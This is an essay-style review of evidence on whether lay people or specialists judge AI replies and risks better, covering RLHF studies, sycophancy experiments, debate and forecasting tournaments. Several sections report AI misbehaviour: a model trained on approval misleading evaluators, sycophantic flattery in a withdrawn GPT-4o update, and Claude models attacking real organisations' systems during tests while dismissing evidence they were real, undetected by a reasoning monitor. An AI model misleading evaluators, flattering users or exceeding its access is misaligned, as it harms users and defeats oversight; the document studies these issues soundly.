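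Hindsight simulation can also miss rare harms, because it samples likely behaviour. If one child in 50 would pick up a metal bowl, then in 49 out of 50 simulated outcomes the child would heat the food safely, and the careless advice would earn good ratings nearly every time. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should remain safe for any conceivable behaviour by its user, including fairly pessimistic cases, because it cannot be certain what the user will do. To meet that standard, designers would probably have to show evaluators the worst plausible outcome as well as the typical one.

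### Approving answers that are hard to check

Unlike the judges in the shop, who lacked a fact, some judges have all the facts but lack the time or skill to work through them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. The models they used are now old, but the experiment is still one of the few to measure the same people's errors in judging a model before and after such training.

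The experiment had two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the reference answers for the stories. Automatic tests, an average of 34 per program, provided the reference answers for the programs.

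| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. The evaluators' error rate in that version was 58.5%, so they would have done better to ignore the model's argument and toss a coin.

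The students who judged programs had technical training and were closer to AI experts than to typical crowd workers, but they still approved almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on each program than they had before the model's training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The trained model's code was harder to read, so they relied more on their own test cases. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five of these tests, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first.

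Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

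Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the experiment exaggerates how strongly this incentive works in practice. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and their criticism does not affect the main finding about people, which is that when answers became more persuasive without becoming more correct, people approved more of the wrong ones.

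The finding concerns how well people judge whether an answer is correct now, under time pressure. Other people had answered the same story questions without a time limit, well enough that their answers served as the reference. Wen and colleagues note that public feedback on language models often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a judgement. More time might help these users as much as training would, but the study did not test this.

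### Lay people and specialists on the same replies

These experiments did not compare the evaluators with experts. In some studies from 2026, experts and non-experts rate the same replies, but the experts specialise in the subject of the reply rather than in AI.

The most detailed comparison concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answer each one in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. They looked for soothing, reframing and endorsing in the replies. If someone writes that a colleague ignored them out of spite, a soothing reply acknowledges that this hurts, a reframing reply suggests another explanation, and an endorsing reply agrees that the colleague was spiteful. Endorsing may feel supportive but can also strengthen a mistaken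 belief.

The raters were 94 lay American adults recruited online and two clinically trained specialists from a university counselling programme. About three lay raters judged each reply, using a simplified version of the specialists' questions, and Chi and colleagues took the majority answer. The table compares these majority answers with the specialists' answers on 60 replies. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

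| Behaviour | Lay majority noticed it when both specialists did | Lay majority said it was absent when both specialists did | Kappa between the two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Lay people missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both specialists had found. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 42% and 75%. Their helpfulness ratings also barely differed between the friend's replies (2.87 out of 4) and the therapist's (2.78), although in the full set of about 9,000 replies the friend endorsed more and reframed less.

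If endorsement were forbidden and 30 in every 100 replies contained it, a lay majority checking the replies for safety would approve 12 of those 30 and about 60 of the other 70. The precision of its approvals would be 60 / 72, or about 83%, compared with 70% for approving everything. About one in six approved replies would still contain endorsement.

Endorsement was also the behaviour on which the specialists disagreed most. Their kappa of 0.40 is only moderate, and with 60 replies the true value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay average agreed with the specialists' average about as well (0.41) as the specialists agreed with each other. This comparison is biased in favour of the lay raters, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. Still, replacing the lay raters with one clinically trained person would not have settled the question.

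Endorsement is not always harmful. Chi and colleagues point out that someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they are right. They analysed single replies and did not follow the people who received such advice, so they did not measure whether it did harm later. A clinician may be better at spotting endorsement but still unable to predict which users it will hurt.

Two other studies found that lay people's opinions of an answer are a poor guide to specialists' opinions. In one, *Faithful or Just Plausible? (2026)*, ten lay people and five physicians rated medical answers from three chatbots. The lay people rated all three chatbots favourably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, but tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. The groups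 were too small to show which pattern is typical.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) is about advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, where bad advice could be dangerous. Experts judged 22 replies perfect, ten of them from GPT and only two from a system called Aimee. Participants nevertheless felt most confident about Aimee's replies and found them the easiest to follow. Their ratings of the replies that experts considered perfect did not differ significantly from their ratings of the rest.

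In both studies, the lay participants rated things such as trust, confidence and ease, while the specialists assessed quality. The results give reason not to treat popularity as a measure of accuracy, but they do not show how many errors lay people would find if asked to look for them. Neither study followed what happened to anyone who acted on the answers.

### When the experts disagree

Experts can disagree even more about AI-written research. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a test in which five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. On average, two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

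This limits how well anyone can appear to do when an expert's opinion is the reference standard. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.58,

which gives *a* = 0.7. A judge who was right every time would then match a single expert only 70% of the time. In the same test, an AI judge, GPT-5.5, matched individual experts 68% of the time, close to this limit. (With ten pairs, the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%.) A lay judge who scored 65% against one expert on such material might be nearly perfect or might share that expert's mistakes, and the score alone could not settle which.

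A majority vote of five experts, each with *a* = 0.7 and independent errors, would be right about 84% of the time, which is still a weak standard for a safety decision.

### Debate between models

Irving and Askell suggested that a debate between two AI systems might correct a judge's mistakes if the judge was good enough to begin with. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For each question they wrote one true and one false statement. One pair differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

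Participants were not experts in these subjects. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement. For comparison, another group questioned a single copy that was assigned one statement to argue for, which could be true or false. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

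| Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

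Debate alone and both kinds of vote produced statistically significant improvements (*p* = .028 for each). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Accuracy did improve, but from a low base. The 57.6% result corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is not significantly better than guessing or than the 48.8% result for people who had a single adviser. Debate seems to have corrected many false beliefs without making the average participant a dependable judge.

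The voting results are better, and people did not have to meet, because Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from answers that individuals had already given. Participants who discussed the debate with one another did not improve, scoring 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after talking. This suggests that designers should collect independent judgements before letting people confer, if they let them confer at all.

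Confidence ratings may be useful where precision matters more than recall. Of the people who had read a debate, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But this confident group made up only 27.6% of the total. A system that treated every less confident approval as a refusal would lose most of the judgements, and a quarter of those it kept would still be wrong.

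The single adviser made participants more confident without making them more accurate. This is worse than one might expect of AI assistance, largely because of the experiment's design. Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser to each side in separate runs, so it argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, and participants had no reason to follow it. Real assistants are presumably right more often than wrong on questions like these, so people who followed them would usually benefit. The experiment shows what happens when an adviser's honesty is in doubt, which is also when people most need to supervise it.

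The same caution applies to replacing people with weaker AI judges. When not instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before the debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Both did far better than the human participants, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. They would lose this advantage on a question whose answer nobody had written down, such as how a new system will affect its users over several years.

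Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no specialists in the subjects checked them. If a statement labelled false was defensible, some of the recorded errors were correct judgements. The questions also already had answers, so the experiment measured present correctness. In a debate about future harm, the honest side would have to persuade the judge without settled facts to cite.

In earlier studies, the benefit of debate depended on who had access to the facts. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories, but longer debates helped more than a single adviser when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. When debaters had no extra information, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Debate may therefore help most when it gives the judge new facts that can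 be quoted. It may help less when judge and debaters have the same evidence and must decide what it implies, as will often be the case with long-term safety.

Nobody had trained these debaters to win, which matters because the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that a model trained for approval can become more convincing when it is wrong. Carro and colleagues mention a study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made the results in mathematics more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Irving and Askell asked how good a judge has to be before debate helps. That question is still open, and the answer may change as the debaters become more skilled.

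### Critiques and other aids

Wen and colleagues list ways to help a judge other than debate, including critiques written by a model, automatically generated test cases, and splitting a task into smaller parts. They observed in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which are the errors judges most need help with. An aid that catches only obvious mistakes could do harm if it led people to trust whatever it didn't flag.

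In the emotional-support study, Chi and colleagues had two language models apply the specialists' scheme to the same replies. On endorsement, the models' agreement with the specialists' average was 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. A program could therefore help lay raters by marking passages that seem to endorse the user's view, so that they can look at them again. Chi and colleagues recommend combining user ratings, clinically informed measures and automatic scoring, but they did not test whether showing lay people the models' findings would improve their judgement. They also warn that models used as judges may miss the same problems as the models that wrote the replies, in which case the program would not mark those passages.

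## Deployed systems: user ratings and later harm

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment liked a misleading chatbot until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, did well in a trial with users, but the company withdrew it within days of release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

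### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed.

Several reward signals score a model's replies during training. OpenAI's update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the user ratings contributed.

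Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the update to a small number of users. The test results were generally good and the users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who try out each new model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

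OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company said the update had encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The case is weaker evidence against lay judgement than it first appears. The mistake was to treat a thumbs-up, which shows only that someone liked a reply, as evidence that the model was safe. Nobody had asked these users whether the replies would be good for them in a month's time, so nobody knows how well they would have answered.

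The trial was also a poor check on the training. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in such trials, along with direct comparisons and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn approving clicks will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not it has become better for its users. The clicks might work better as a warning, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A rise in thumbs-down clicks would therefore be a reason to investigate.

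Lay users may also have helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend and thanked those who had spoken up. It did not say whether users or staff noticed the problem first.

The expert testers gave a somewhat better warning than the trial, since they were right to feel uneasy. But their unease was too vague to identify the problem, and OpenAI did not say how many of them shared it or how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their expertise was in designing models. A clinician might have noticed sooner that the model was reinforcing people's anger, though neither account includes a clinician's opinion.

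When user trials conflicted with testers' qualitative warnings, OpenAI gave more weight to the trials, which produced numbers. If an objection from either users or testers had been enough to block a release, the update would not have gone out, though such a rule would also hold up some good updates. OpenAI has since moved towards this rule. It promised to block releases over qualitative warnings even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before release.

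It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with harms that people eventually notice, but it may not help someone whom a chatbot has gradually convinced that they are always right, because that person could stay satisfied indefinitely.

Neither account measures harm to anyone. They describe behaviour that the company considered unsafe and removed within days, so they can't show how it would have affected people over months.

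### Flattery in controlled experiments

A year later, experiments with random assignment supported part of OpenAI's explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,405 people in the United States for three experiments on what happens when people ask AI about a quarrel and it takes their side.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person in question to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions and another not to.

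The table gives the estimated difference that endorsement made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
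| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, endorsement made people about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the replies about 9% higher. Neither change is large, but a company that chose between the two chatbots by their ratings would pick the one that left people less inclined to apologise.

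Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In the letters, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

The researchers also varied the tone of the replies and whether they were said to come from a person or an AI system, but neither significantly affected people's judgements of the conflict. Participants who received warm, human-like replies did not differ significantly from those who received neutral ones in how convinced they were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Participants rated replies labelled as human as better and more trustworthy, but replies labelled as AI-written influenced them just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-written may therefore make people more sceptical of it without reducing its influence on them.

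Greater familiarity with AI did not seem to protect participants either, since the effects of flattery remained when Cheng and colleagues controlled for familiarity. This is some reason to doubt that AI experts would be immune, although the researchers did not recruit a group of experts to test this.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and did not include a neutral reply (the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement). Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the experiments don't show whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do right after reading or chatting, and nobody checked later whether they had apologised.

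In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers, who were presumably lay people too, had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants were less ready to see this when they took the person's place and read a flattering reply. This suggests that user ratings are weak partly because people are rating advice about themselves. Designers could ask uninvolved people instead, but that would only partly solve the problem, since the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study had no stake in the conversations and still often missed endorsement.

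Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. In the 2025 version of their work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants who became more convinced that they were right may have been right, and it is hard to call their reluctance to apologise a harm.

The 2026 study also measured how often 11 language models flattered people when given no special instructions. On 2,000 posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. GPT-4o was one of these models and most companies have since released newer ones, so the figure may not describe the chatbots people use now. The findings about people's reactions should stay relevant for longer.

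### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). At the end, they compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

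Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

At the same level of daily use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. The expressive-voice group did not differ significantly from the text group in how much they socialised (*p* = .09).

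Comparing people "after the same amount of daily use" is a problem, however, because the version they received influenced how long they talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the expressive-voice group 6.16. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but this comparison partly undoes that. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is a fairly heavy user in the text group and an average one in the expressive-voice group, so the two may be different kinds of people. The adjusted figures therefore do not establish that giving someone a voice chatbot makes them less lonely or less dependent.

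The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less socialising. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels on these measures. But people chose how long to talk, so something that happened during the month, such as the end of a relationship, could have caused both the loneliness and the extra conversation.

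The trial did not directly test lay foresight, because it did not ask participants to predict how the chatbot would affect them. Its most relevant data are on use and trust. People usually spend more time on things they like, and participants who spent more time with the chatbot did worse. An exploratory analysis also found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. If these patterns are causal, a company that counts longer use as success will sometimes reward harm. But participants with the expressive voice used the chatbot most, and they were less dependent than text users with equal use, so the results do not support a simple rule that whatever people enjoy is bad for them.

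Most participants in the trial did not use the chatbot heavily. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, or about two and a half hours over the whole month. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The results therefore don't cover people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night, or effects that take longer than a month to appear.

### What specialists failed to foresee

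Specialists also approve things that turn out badly. The AI company Anthropic disclosed a failure in its own safety testing in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It had been measuring how well its Claude models could break into computer systems, using invented companies on a network that was supposed to be sealed off. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the specialist firm that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

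Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, but began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

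In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that it had overlooked in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

The first error came from poor supervision more than from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Its specialists obviously knew about these ordinary precautions. They had also wrongly told the models that there was no internet access, and had not told them which systems were off limits.

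A second error was about how the models would behave. Anthropic had tested them for misconduct before release, but said this testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its intended limits. The specialists had foreseen the general kind of problem, but not how severe it could be or in which test it would occur. They had reported milder forms of the same behaviour before, and Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), described the breaches as a kind of threat that experts had long feared.

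Anthropic's specialists also changed their minds about what had happened. In July, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, which it believed had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this was too generous, because the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When the researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. The company said it should not have relied on a model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

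These incidents suggest that hindsight feedback is harder to give well than it appeared in the experiments with robots and online shops. Specialists who had seen the consequences and the model's written reasoning still got their first explanation partly wrong. When Anthropic tested a program for monitoring such reasoning on the most worrying incident, the program treated the model's statement that nothing was real as true and did not flag the incident.

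The figures also show that a high success rate can mean little. The incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run without a known breach counts as safe, a decision to permit all of these runs would have been right more than 99.99% of the time, by the measure of precision used for the crowd's constraints. That would be excellent for a tutoring program's hints, but it was evidently not good enough here, because a single wrong permission let a model enter a stranger's computer system.

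Anthropic wrote these accounts about itself, and it engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to conduct an independent investigation. Anthropic treats an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026 as separate. A Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet in that case too, but the company explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had given it access on purpose, so a forgotten connection cannot explain the incident.

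### Why these cases do not settle who judges better

The GPT-4o update and the Anthropic incidents are not enough to show how often experts see what users miss, or how often experts miss problems themselves. Both cases became public because something had gone wrong. Knowing how often a group's warnings are right also requires the cases in which it warned and nothing happened.

Suppose a company releases 100 updates, five of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about four of those five. If they also feel uneasy about four of the 95 harmless updates, half of their warnings are correct, and the company should take each one seriously. If they feel uneasy about 40 of the harmless updates, only one warning in 11 is correct. In either case, the testers could say after a harmful update that they had sensed something was off, so OpenAI's account of a single update doesn't show which case applies.

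Comparing lay people with experts would require such figures for both groups, on the same decisions. Nobody recorded advance predictions from a panel of either group about whether the GPT-4o update would harm its users or whether Anthropic's tests were safe to run. An outsider might have asked whether anyone had checked that the machines were really offline, but most outsiders would probably have assumed that the specialists had.

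Companies could collect this evidence from now on by asking both groups before every release and keeping the answers. Some outcomes would still be missing, because if a company withholds an update after testers object, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

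## Surveys and forecasting records that compare lay people with experts

Researchers have compared the judgements of lay people and experts on subjects including ordinary causes of death and the pace of AI progress, though nobody recorded either group's predictions about the GPT-4o update. They have also surveyed both groups about what they fear, or which lives they would save.

### Why lay people and experts rank hazards differently

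In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked 31 environmental problems. They put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom contrasts this ranking with opinion polls from about the same time, in which the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution first and ranked indoor air pollution, such as radon, much lower.

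The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators asked experts and three groups of lay Americans to rate the risks of activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each one killed per year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62, which could mean that the public had its facts wrong. In a later paper, *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic wrote that regulators should first understand how people think about risk, because well-intended policies might otherwise fail.

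The lay ratings were still systematic. In two of the groups, they had a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of four other answers from the same people: how many people they thought the activity killed, how much deadlier they thought a disastrous year would be than an ordinary one, how much they dreaded the activity, and how severe they thought its consequences were.

Lay people and experts were therefore partly answering different questions. Suppose hazard A kills 100 people every year, one at a time, while hazard B kills nobody for a century and then 5,000 people in a single accident, an average of 50 a year. Someone who counts deaths will rank A higher. Someone who thinks it worse to lose a whole town at once may rank B higher without making a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that B kills 500 people a year would also rank B higher.

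When lay people disagree with experts in a survey, they may have missed something or may care about something else. To tell which, researchers have to ask for something they can check, such as a number of deaths. It is also hard to tell which explanation applies in the studies that compared lay people's opinions of chatbot replies with clinicians' opinions.

### Whether experts judge risk more accurately

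*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) examined the nine studies that had by then compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with judgements of risk. For example, if men tend to rate a hazard lower than women do, and most of the experts in a study are men, the experts' lower ratings may have nothing to do with their training.

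The lack of evidence on whether experts judge risks more accurately than lay people does not establish that the two groups are equally good. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) identified only one earlier study that had checked how accurately both groups judged the size of risks. In that study, 15 experts from various fields came closer to the true annual death rates than lay people did.

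Wright and colleagues used a larger and more uniform group of experts, insurance underwriters, who judge risks for a living. They asked the underwriters and a group of university students how often various life-threatening events happen and kill people, rather than for a general "risk" rating that people could interpret in their own way. The underwriters did better on several measures, but the differences were small. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die from each condition and underestimated how many times deadlier some conditions were than others. Both were still quite good at ranking the conditions.

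People who rank risks correctly can help a designer tell which of two actions is riskier, but setting a cut-off for a constraint also requires judging the size of the risk. If people overestimate every danger, they will forbid too much, which lowers recall but not precision. Underestimating the differences between dangers is more of a problem, because any cut-off is then likely to treat serious and slight risks too much alike. CarefulCar players made a similar mistake on the ice, where their answers hardly reflected that a crash was 20 times less likely on one route than on another. The underwriters' experience evidently did not prevent them from underestimating such differences.

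### A forecasting tournament

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The 169 participants made predictions about technology and catastrophic risk and tried to persuade one another. One group consisted of specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The other consisted of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

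By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

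| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the specialists were less wrong. But anyone who expected AI to advance quickly, whatever their reason, would have done better on all four questions, so these are not really four separate tests.

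The climate questions suggest that superior knowledge may not explain why the specialists' AI forecasts were more accurate. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, perhaps because people who devote their careers to a subject tend to expect a lot to happen in it. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

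Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters may well have no formal training in AI, so this is evidence that people without such training can predict as well as specialists if they are selected for their forecasting skill. The nearest equivalent in constraint specification would be to choose judges by their record on questions with known answers.

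The institute also tested educated members of the public, who did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. That score would rank about 97th among 100 participants. This is the strongest evidence in these records for doubting lay judgement, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge, because the tournament's participants also had months of practice and argument.

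Individual participants, both superforecasters and specialists, did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change does well on such questions but would give no warning of something new.

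Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Combining forecasts may help the public too. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast once ranked second, directly behind the superforecasters, on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of how well language models predict events. Most of the competitors were language models of the time, so the public had beaten those models but had not been shown to match specialists. A year later, the median public forecast had fallen to 22nd.

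That test uses the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model in that comparison, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A language model that forecasts better than the typical member of the public could be an aid to lay judges, though good forecasts of ordinary events do not guarantee good forecasts of what an AI system will do to its users.

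### Accuracy now and risk later

The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gave no reason to favour the forecasters who feared AI over those who dismissed the danger, or the reverse.

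This result compares the participants with one another, and they were a fairly select group. It does not show whether the much larger gap between them and the public also holds for long-range questions. Still, it removes the most obvious argument for letting good forecasters decide about long-term safety, which is that they have done well on shorter-range questions. The next large set of answers is due in 2030 and will allow a comparison over eight years instead of three.

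### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

A newer survey includes forecasts from all three groups that can be checked against events. METR measures an AI model by the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of this measure at 80% reliability, made between 20 April and 11 May.

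| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task length reached by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is already above the public's median forecast for the whole year, and it is 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. The forecasts run to the end of December, so they can't be given a final score yet, but all three medians will probably be too low.

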